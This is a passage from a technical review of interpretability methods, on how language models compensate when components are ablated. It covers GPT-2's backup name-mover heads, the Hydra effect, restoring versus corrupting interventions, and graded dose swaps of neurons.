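An intervention on one part of a network also changes the input to every later part. In Liu and Chen's planted pathways, later units then produced the donor's behaviour through a route that ordinary inputs never use. Later units can also compensate when an experimenter removes a part, so the behaviour survives and the removed part looks less important than it is. The best-documented case comes from the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues also used.

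### The circuit that completes a name

GPT-2 small should complete "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on 100,000 sentences of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them, with average log odds (known as the logit difference) of 3.56. The researchers then worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible.

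An attention head assigns a weight to each token up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the residual stream at the current token. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps.

1. At the second "John", nine heads detect by two different routes that this name has occurred before.
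2. Four heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the last token and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

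Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers are indispensable, as this account suggests, by removing all three and replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that mention three unrelated names. The log odds fell by only 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then measured every remaining head's direct effect, which is the change in the output when one head's value changes and all other heads stay fixed. Heads that had contributed little before the removal were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cut-off they acknowledge was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one appears to track the subjects of clauses.

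The two negative name movers also changed. One lowered the right name's score by less than before, and the other began to raise it. So the model kept its answer partly because some heads contributed more to it and partly because the negative name movers reduced its score less.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model on a different task. They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

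They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, and by the fall in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer also disrupts the later layers that depend on it.

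In the paper's examples, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. For example, if a layer contributes 10 points directly and later layers make up 7, removing it lowers the score by only 3.

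Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that can compensate.

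Newer work finds both kinds of response in other models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As the experiment went on, the backup heads' contribution rose, while copy suppression, in which heads lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat, fell almost to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats compensation as a fixed opposing weight that is already present before an ablation releases it.

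### Restoring a part and corrupting it

These studies showed that removing a part can understate its importance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (June 2026), gave a formula for the discrepancy.

The clean run uses an ordinary sentence, and the corrupted run uses one that lacks the information needed for the answer. Let $Y(m, r)$ be the model's output when the part under study has value $m$ and everything that bypasses it has value $r$, where 1 means the value from the clean run and 0 means the value from the corrupted run. The later layers compute their values from whatever they receive.

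An experimenter can restore the part in the corrupted run or corrupt it in the clean run:

$$\text{restoring} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0), \qquad \text{corrupting} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1).$$

Restoring corresponds to a keep test and corrupting to a remove test, with the corrupted run supplying the replacement values. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{corrupting} - \text{restoring} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

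Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first effect the pure indirect effect and the second the natural indirect effect. The four rules for the network with two hidden bits illustrate what the interaction measures, where $a$ is the part and $b$ is the rest.

| Rule | Restoring $a$ | Corrupting $a$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| output $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| output $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ or $b$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
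| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Under "$a$ or $b$", restoring $a$ switches the output on, but corrupting $a$ does nothing because $b$ is still 1. The reverse is true under "$a$ and $b$". If the output were the sum $a + b$, both effects would be 1 and the interaction would be zero, because each bit would add the same amount regardless of the other's value.

The interaction is a joint effect of $a$ and $b$, not an error in measuring $a$, so neither of these effects alone is the real importance of $a$. Restoring a part measures what it can do when the rest of the network lacks the information, while corrupting it measures what the network loses when the rest still has the information. Averaging the two effects gives one half for both "or" and "and", which hides the difference between a part that another can replace and a part that works only in combination with another.

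### How far the two measures disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes a noun between singular and plural. On name completion it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, it was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The lowest value they mention is 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on sentences about the years a war began and ended.

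The disagreement depends on how far apart the two runs are. Suppose that the output is

$$Y = m + r + mr,$$

and that $m$ and $r$ both go from 0 in the corrupted run to $\delta$ in the clean run. Restoring the part then has an effect of $\delta$, corrupting it has an effect of $\delta + \delta^2$, and the interaction is $\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0.1$ the effects are 0.10 and 0.11, so either will do. At $\delta = 2$ they are 2 and 6.

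The general formula has the same form. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the part's output between the two runs and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where the matrix $\bar H$ measures how curved the later computation is, averaged over the states between the four combinations. The interaction vanishes if either change is zero or if the later layers simply add the two contributions. As a check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the values of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted while leaving the rest alone. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when only $\delta_M$ changes and the curvature stays about the same.

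The formula also explains why some benchmarks don't reveal the problem. Researchers often test their methods on small transformers whose weights a compiler generates from a known program. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero everywhere, largely because the compiler stores each variable in its own subspace. A method that ranks components correctly in these models may still fail on a trained network.

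Choosing similar runs makes the interaction smaller and reduces the risk of creating unnatural states, but it can hide parts of the mechanism. If the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, one name still occurs twice, so the heads that detect the repetition do much the same thing in both runs. Corrupting them has less effect as a result. Four of these heads, the induction heads, drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names.

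### What each measure misses in GPT-2

The individual heads show how large the errors can be. The values below are changes in log odds, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. A positive value means the head's clean output helps the right answer. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Head | Role | Restoring | Corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
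| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | detects the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored, but only the twelfth largest when corrupted. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd. Corrupting it slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name, so a remove test alone would suggest that this name mover hurts performance.

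Restoring doesn't reveal the role of the heads that find the repeated name, because the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John. Even if head 5.5 supplies the right signal about which name to avoid, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, so the log odds of "Mary" over "John" hardly change. Yet the model clearly uses this head, since corrupting it in an ordinary sentence lowers those log odds by 1.08.

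The effects of corrupting groups of heads cannot be predicted from measurements of one head at a time. Corrupting only the circuit's 26 heads lowered the log odds by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from corrupting all 144 heads. The smaller intervention did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the log odds by 1.44, so those heads help when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is corrupted, corrupting them as well raises the log odds by about 1.08, so their uncorrupted outputs must then favour the wrong name.

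A negative interaction is not enough to identify a head as a backup for the name movers, even though "$a$ or $b$" produces one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the three name movers and then measured the other heads again. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had almost the same effect as before, although all three have negative interactions. A single head's interaction reflects its relation to all the rest of the model, and these heads evidently overlap with something other than the name movers.

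The biggest changes came from heads that normally lower the log odds of the right answer. Corrupting head 10.7 had raised the log odds by 1.25, but lowered them by 0.27 once the name movers were corrupted. Head 11.2, which favours "John", also switched from harmful to helpful. Among the other backups, head 10.2 changed most, its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. It fits the idea of a backup as a spare part that waits for a failure better than most of the group does.

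### Removing the main heads first

Testing every combination of heads would reveal all the interactions, but 144 heads have $2^{144}$ combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) describes a four-step search that takes less compute, for experimenters who already know the main heads.

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main heads together and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
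3. With the main heads still missing, remove each candidate again and measure the change from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the candidates by the difference.

The measure covers the whole next-word distribution, so it needs no right answer. If removing a head changes the score of word $i$ by $v_i$, the size of the change is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

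averaged over prompts. Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for word $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_i$ weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting $\bar v$ discards shifts that affect all words equally, which leave the probabilities unchanged.

The first measurement must be subtracted because a head that matters equally in both conditions is not a backup. In the two-bit network, where $a$ is the main part, consider the output "$a$ or $b$". Removing $b$ has an effect of 0 while $a$ is present and 1 once $a$ is gone, so $b$ scores 1. For "$a$ and $b$", the effects are 1 and 0, so $b$ scores −1. In both cases the score is the interaction with its sign reversed.

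Measuring the effect of one unit at a time in the intact network can miss a perfect backup. In "$a$ or $b$", removing $b$ changes nothing as long as $a$ is 1, just as if $b$ were irrelevant. The paper proves that a unit's activation and gradient can also fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit.

In GPT-2 small, the experimenters set the three name movers to zero. These heads had directly contributed 2.52 to the log odds on their prompts, but the log odds fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the known backup group, mostly because their combined contribution was no longer negative.

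Removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.28 and removing the backups alone reduced it by 0.30, but removing both groups reduced it by 1.30. We would expect this if each group can largely compensate for the loss of the other.

The ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from the other candidates (chance is 0.5). The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, also measured in the intact model, scored 0.93. To test whether removing any three heads would give a similar ranking, the experimenters searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the score averaged about 0.40. All the known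 backups are in the last three layers, but depth alone doesn't explain the result, because the ranking still scored 0.909 among heads in those layers.

Normalisation accounts for only a small part of the backups' response. GPT-2 divides its state by a measure of the state's spread before each layer, so removing a large contribution shrinks the divisor and makes everything else count for more. When the experimenters fixed these divisors at their normal values, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the score rose to 0.983.

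To test whether the selected heads support the answer, the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight candidates at their values in the intact model. This prevented the candidates from responding to the removal, and the log odds fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed in the same way lowered the log odds by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. However, holding heads chosen because they tend to be active together with the name movers lowered them by 1.97, so a large drop in this test doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

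The whole procedure takes 283 passes over the prompts and about six seconds for GPT-2 small on one graphics processor. For Llama-3.1-8B it takes six minutes.

### Limits of the search

Despite a score of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight known backups in its top eight, and six in its top 20. The other four candidates in the top eight may be unrecorded backups or mistakes. GPT-2's name-completion circuit is the only one with documented backups, so the ranking can't be checked against known backups in another circuit.

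The known labels also favour methods that measure direct effects, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after removal. Ranking heads by the change in direct effect scores 0.971. To avoid this bias, the experimenters made another list of five dormant heads without removing anything, using only where the heads attend, what they copy and how little they contribute. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list.

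Results elsewhere are weaker. In twelve tests with four different sets of main heads, the experimenters compared the ranking with how much repair each head did. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, they removed induction heads along with ten heads that the method had selected. This always did more damage than removing ten random heads with the induction heads. But in three of the eight models, it did less damage than removing ten heads chosen by their effect in the intact model.

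The method also requires knowing the main heads first, and it tests the removal of only one further candidate at a time. If a network outputs "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" and $a$ has been removed, removing either $b$ or $c$ alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output on. Both therefore score zero, even though each is a working backup. Backups in real networks usually restore only part of what was lost, which makes them easier to detect, but the search could still miss those behind a well-protected behaviour.

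### What compensation does to the remove and keep tests

A part can matter even if removing it has almost no effect, because another part may substitute for it, or the removal may also have switched off something that opposed it. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly relaxed about this because compensation is usually incomplete. If other parts restore 70 per cent of the effect, the remaining 30 per cent is still visible. That is reasonable for the layers that McGrath and colleagues studied, but less reassuring for GPT-2's name movers, where 95 per cent of the log odds remained after all three were removed.

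Repeating the remove test with the later units held at their ordinary values helps to tell these cases apart. Because the later units can't respond, the test measures only the part's direct effect. In the example where a layer contributes 10 points and later layers make up for 7 of them, the ordinary test gives 3 and this one gives 10. However, this test misses effects that pass through later units. Head 5.5 works entirely through later heads, so holding those heads fixed would make it look useless.

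In a keep test, the experimenter randomises everything except the part being tested, including the backups, so they can't restore the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the kept part is therefore sufficient for it. But the test also randomises any opposing heads, which can make the kept part look stronger than it is in ordinary runs. Suppose a part adds 3 to the output and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the part adds. The ordinary output is 2. If the experimenter keeps the part and replaces the later head's output with unrelated values that average zero, the output averages 3.

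A successful keep test also doesn't show that the list of parts is complete. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads, replaced all the others with averages, and got 87 per cent of the model's log odds. They then tried a smaller circuit without any backup or negative heads. Its log odds differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so the smaller circuit did slightly better on the keep test even though it left out relevant heads.

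Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit alone and from the whole model and checks that performance falls by the same amount in both. If a model contains two interchangeable circuits and the experimenter has found only one, removing that circuit's heads leaves nothing of the proposed explanation, but the model still works because it can use the other circuit. The 26 heads passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in log odds, or 87 per cent of the original value.

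## Graded interventions on true-or-false answers in four language models

When an experimenter removes GPT-2's name-mover heads, other heads contribute more to the right answer. These other heads may have been inactive until the removal activated them, or they may have been counteracting the name movers all along, in which case the removal only ended that opposition. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tried to distinguish between these explanations by weakening a signal in steps instead of deleting it.

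Like McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared total with direct effects in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, but they studied single attention heads on general text. On average, the network partly made up for the loss of many late heads, but the amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

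They did find two partial explanations. Changes in normalisation made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution in many layers. They also found neurons that already counteracted the head in ordinary runs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, so 0.7 seems to have been repaired, but the neuron has only stopped subtracting. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation.

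### A dose for the core neurons

The experimenters used four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model classified statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail, such as the city where a landmark stands. For each model, the experimenters kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average score of the right answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's.

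Ahmad and colleagues then identified a core of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement reduced the total margin by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent, which they describe as the core's share of the effect. This overstates the core's share, because swapping the whole state would turn each statement's verdict into its partner's and so reduce the total margin by 200 per cent. The core's share of that whole-state effect is 26 to 28 per cent. The average verdict stayed correct in all four models when only the core neurons were swapped.

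To weaken the core's signal gradually, let $a$ be a core neuron's value on a statement and $a'$ its value on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a' - a$, the experimenters set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At +1 the neuron keeps its own value, at 0 it takes the midpoint between its own value and its partner's, which favours neither statement, and at −1 it takes the partner's value. Doses below −1 move it past the partner's value.

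### Where the usual ablations land

Solving the formula for $\lambda$ gives the dose that any replacement value $v$ delivers:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. In another pair, the values are 2.1 and 1.9. The table gives the doses for the true statements.

| Replacement value | Dose, pair with 3 and 1 | Dose, pair with 2.1 and 1.9 |
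|---|---|---|
| zero | −2 | −20 |
| average over the data set, here 2.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| value from another statement, here 3.2 | +1.2 | +12 |

On the true statements, replacement with zero reverses the signal, and the other two values leave some of it in place or strengthen it, so none of the replacements simply removes it. The same replacement is a larger dose when the two statements in a pair differ less. On the false partners, every sign in the table changes, so zero strengthens the signal.

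In the real models, replacing the core neurons' values with their averages produced doses as large as 5.1. Replacing them with values from another true-or-false statement instead gives a dose near +1 when that statement has the same answer and near −1 when it has the opposite one.

The dose alone also doesn't show that a constant replacement, which gives both statements of a pair the same value, can remove the difference between them but can't reverse it. A graded swap moves the two values towards each other and, below a dose of 0, past each other.

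### Measuring another unit inside the disturbed model

The experimenters next used a second intervention inside the first to find out what another unit contributes while the core is at a given dose.

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on a statement and record the verdict margin.
2. Apply the same dose on the partner statement, and record the other unit's value there.
3. Return to the original statement, keep the core at dose $\lambda$, and overwrite the other unit with the recorded value.
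4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

The result, $E(\lambda)$, measures how much the unit's own value supported the right answer. A negative result means the value worked against the right answer. The core has the same value in both runs on the original statement, so its direct effect on the margin cancels.

Intermediate doses matter because very different units can look the same at the two ends of the range. For example, two hypothetical units could both contribute nothing in an ordinary run and 0.4 once the core's signal is gone, yet differ at the doses in between.

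| Dose | Contribution of $0.4 - 0.4\lambda$ | Unit that switches on below a dose of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Other sources contribute a steady 0.4 to the unit with the straight line, but the core's signal cancels this contribution in ordinary runs. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would conclude that both units were dormant backups, but could distinguish them by also testing a dose of 0.5.

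### A nearly straight response

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

to each unit, using doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core. If it is negative, the unit opposes the core's signal, and if it is positive, the unit reinforces it. The baseline, own, is what remains when the core favours neither answer. They allowed different baselines for true and false statements but only one slope.

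Of 81 units after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were opposing and 16 were reinforcing. Most of the units were single neurons, and the rest were directions within attention heads or feed-forward layers.

One of the strongest neurons is number 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen, which lowers the score of "false" when its value is positive. Its baseline on true statements is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16.

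| Dose | Measured contribution, true statements | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.86 | −2.94 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| −3 | +2.93 | +1.71 |
| −5 | +3.95 | +4.03 |
| −7 | +4.08 | +6.35 |

Normally, this neuron pushes strongly against the right answer. Removing the core's signal would reduce that push by 1.16, but the neuron would still push against the right answer by 1.78, for reasons unrelated to the core. An experimenter who saw only the reduction might mistake it for repair. The neuron starts to favour the right answer only somewhere between −1 and −3, where the core's value is more extreme than either statement produces.

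Reinforcing units change in the opposite direction. A Qwen neuron that promotes "yes" supported the right answer by 0.16 on true statements and 0.49 on false ones in ordinary runs, but by 0.06 and 0.10 at a dose of −1. Intervening on the core therefore weakens some later units and reduces the opposition from others.

After fixing the lines, the experimenters ran new tests at doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma, 0.90 in Qwen and 0.91 in Llama. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the average. These lines had separate baselines, which replaced a simpler version with a single baseline that scored −0.41 in Mistral. If the experimenters made that change after these tests, Mistral's 0.65 is not purely a forecast.

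### What the weights predict

A neuron adds its output to the residual stream in a fixed direction, and later units read the stream through fixed weights. Without running any prompts, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output direction matches each later unit's input weights, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. Across the four models, the rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

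This makes it less likely that the slopes are a by-product of the swapping procedure. However, the match only roughly predicts which units depend more on the core, and it doesn't predict whether they oppose or reinforce it. It also correlates about as well with a unit's contribution in ordinary runs, so it may identify units that matter to the verdict in general. Finally, it doesn't capture influence through attention patterns.

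### How far the line supports the claim

The experimenters chose units by looking for directions whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Qwen alone has 6,310 such directions, of which they tested 22. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of how common opposition is in a whole model. They estimate that the compensating units restored only 6 to 11 per cent of the lost margin in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, so other units could still work differently.

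The line also holds only between the core's two natural values. In the Qwen neuron, the response is steeper than the line just beyond −1 and later levels off. The claim that opposing units turn into supporters is limited too, because 32 of the 53 units whose change of sign the experimenters could locate changed sign only at core values beyond −1, which neither statement produces.

Ahmad and colleagues report that, even within the natural range, two other methods predicted the held-out results better than a straight line did. Measured by squared error relative to measurement noise, joining the neighbouring measurements did about four times better and a quadratic curve about six times better. The curvature is small, and including it changed the slopes by only 0.6 to 2.5 per cent. Their tests support a smooth, roughly proportional response, but don't establish that it follows a straight line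 rather than another smooth curve.

The published curves are also averages over hundreds of pairs, which can hide abrupt switches. If a unit stayed idle on each pair until the dose passed a threshold, and the thresholds were spread evenly between +1 and −1, each pair's curve would be a step but the average would be a straight line. Curves for individual pairs would show whether this happens. For the strongest opposing units, the ordinary run is already good evidence that they are not idle, since an idle unit could not contribute −2.86 there.

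Normalisation explains little of the response, since it could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three units examined most closely. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a large contribution usually shrinks the state that the network normalises, whereas a swap puts another contribution in its place.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separately estimates how much repair comes from components that stop opposing the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, removing ten heads that retrieve a name led to 0.97 points of repair in the log odds. Heads already known to suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of these points, and the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51. Some of the 0.51 may also come from reduced opposition, because that group can include neurons that oppose the answer, but the experiment doesn't separate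 this from new activity.

The known suppressing heads also mattered less in larger models. When damage removed 0.5 points of direct support, their opposition weakened, which offset about 73 per cent of the loss in Pythia-410M but only slightly more than 10 per cent in Pythia-12B. An explanation based on a few small or medium-sized models may therefore not hold for larger ones.

### The same test on GPT-2's heads

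Ahmad and colleagues also applied the doses to name completion in GPT-2 small, as a check on a task and components they had not chosen. The core was name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner sentence swapped the two names. Of ten later heads in the published circuit, seven responded reliably and almost linearly, and all seven opposed the core.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Slope |
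|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004, not reliable |

The slopes agree with the changes Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in these heads after completely corrupting the name movers. Most of the measured opposition comes from one head, and the backup heads depend much less on the core.

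*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. The two papers conflict less than their descriptions suggest, because a method that ranks heads by how much their effect grows after a removal can find both idle heads and heads whose contribution the core had been cancelling. The dose curves favour a gradual response for the five backup heads with reliable slopes, but provide very little evidence about the backups whose slopes are close to zero.

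Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was an exception because its response fell and then rose. When the experimenters put head 10.7 under the same dose as the core, the curve became nearly straight and its $R^2$ rose from 0.41 to 0.97. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the core partly through head 10.7, though the experimenters found this plausible explanation after seeing the exception. The GPT-2 slopes also depend on the ordinary run. Without it, two of the later heads lost their reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8, whose activity the swap can't change, gained one.

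### From one neuron to a subspace

An all-or-nothing randomisation averages the response over the doses that the replacement values deliver. If the response is linear, this average equals the response at the average dose, but if it is nonlinear, the average can mislead. Suppose a unit contributes nothing when the dose $\lambda$ is 0 or above, and $-\lambda$ when it is below 0. With half the replacements at +1 and half at −1, the average dose is 0 and the average contribution is 0.5, even though the unit contributes nothing when the core's signal is absent. A dose curve shows the effect of removing the signal separately from the effect of reversing it.

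The same procedure could apply to a subspace. If $h$ is the state in one run, $h'$ the state in a matched run and $P$ the projection onto the chosen dimensions, the graded state is

$$h(\lambda) = h + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,P(h' - h).$$

A dose of +1 changes nothing, and a dose of −1 injects the other run's values into the chosen dimensions, as in an ordinary subspace injection. For the maze agent, $h$ and $h'$ could be the memories of two solved mazes, and the experimenter could check whether the agent's route changes gradually or all at once.

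Random noise gives even less control over the dose here than in a single neuron. If the noise is spread evenly over the 73 dimensions that Tang and colleagues chose, on average only 1/73 of its squared length, or 1.4 per cent, lies along the line between the two states. The rest moves the state in directions unrelated to the difference between the two runs. A graded swap avoids these extra changes.

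Other experiments give less reason to expect a linear response, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the whole residual stream at an early layer of six language models and measured the change near the output. Rotations had little effect until they passed a threshold, which depended on the direction. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar result in GPT-2, whose output changed nonlinearly as experimenters moved between two recorded states. A flat start to a subspace's dose curve could therefore reflect the network's general tolerance of small changes rather than a backup that had yet to switch on.

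Adding up the curves of single dimensions also cannot give the curve for moving them together. In Mistral, at doses of −1 and −3, swapping both core neurons changed the opposing units by more than the sum of the changes from swapping each alone. The experimenter has to move the chosen dimensions together, and then repeat the doses in random subspaces with changes of the same size.

Varying the complement's dose as well would connect the curve to the keep and remove tests. Doses of +1, 0 and −1 for each part give nine combinations. Four are the familiar cases of no injection, whole-state injection, injection of the subspace alone and injection of the complement alone. The other five would show how the behaviour changes between these extremes, and whether the subspace's effect depends on how much of the original signal remains in the complement.

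Intermediate doses are also harder to keep natural in a subspace with many dimensions than in a single neuron. For a neuron, every dose between +1 and −1 lies between two values that the network produced. In a subspace, the midpoint of two natural states can be unnatural. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle, the midpoint of two of them lies inside it. Where suitable inputs exist, the experimenter can instead inject states recorded from intermediate cases and compare the resulting curve with the one from interpolated doses.
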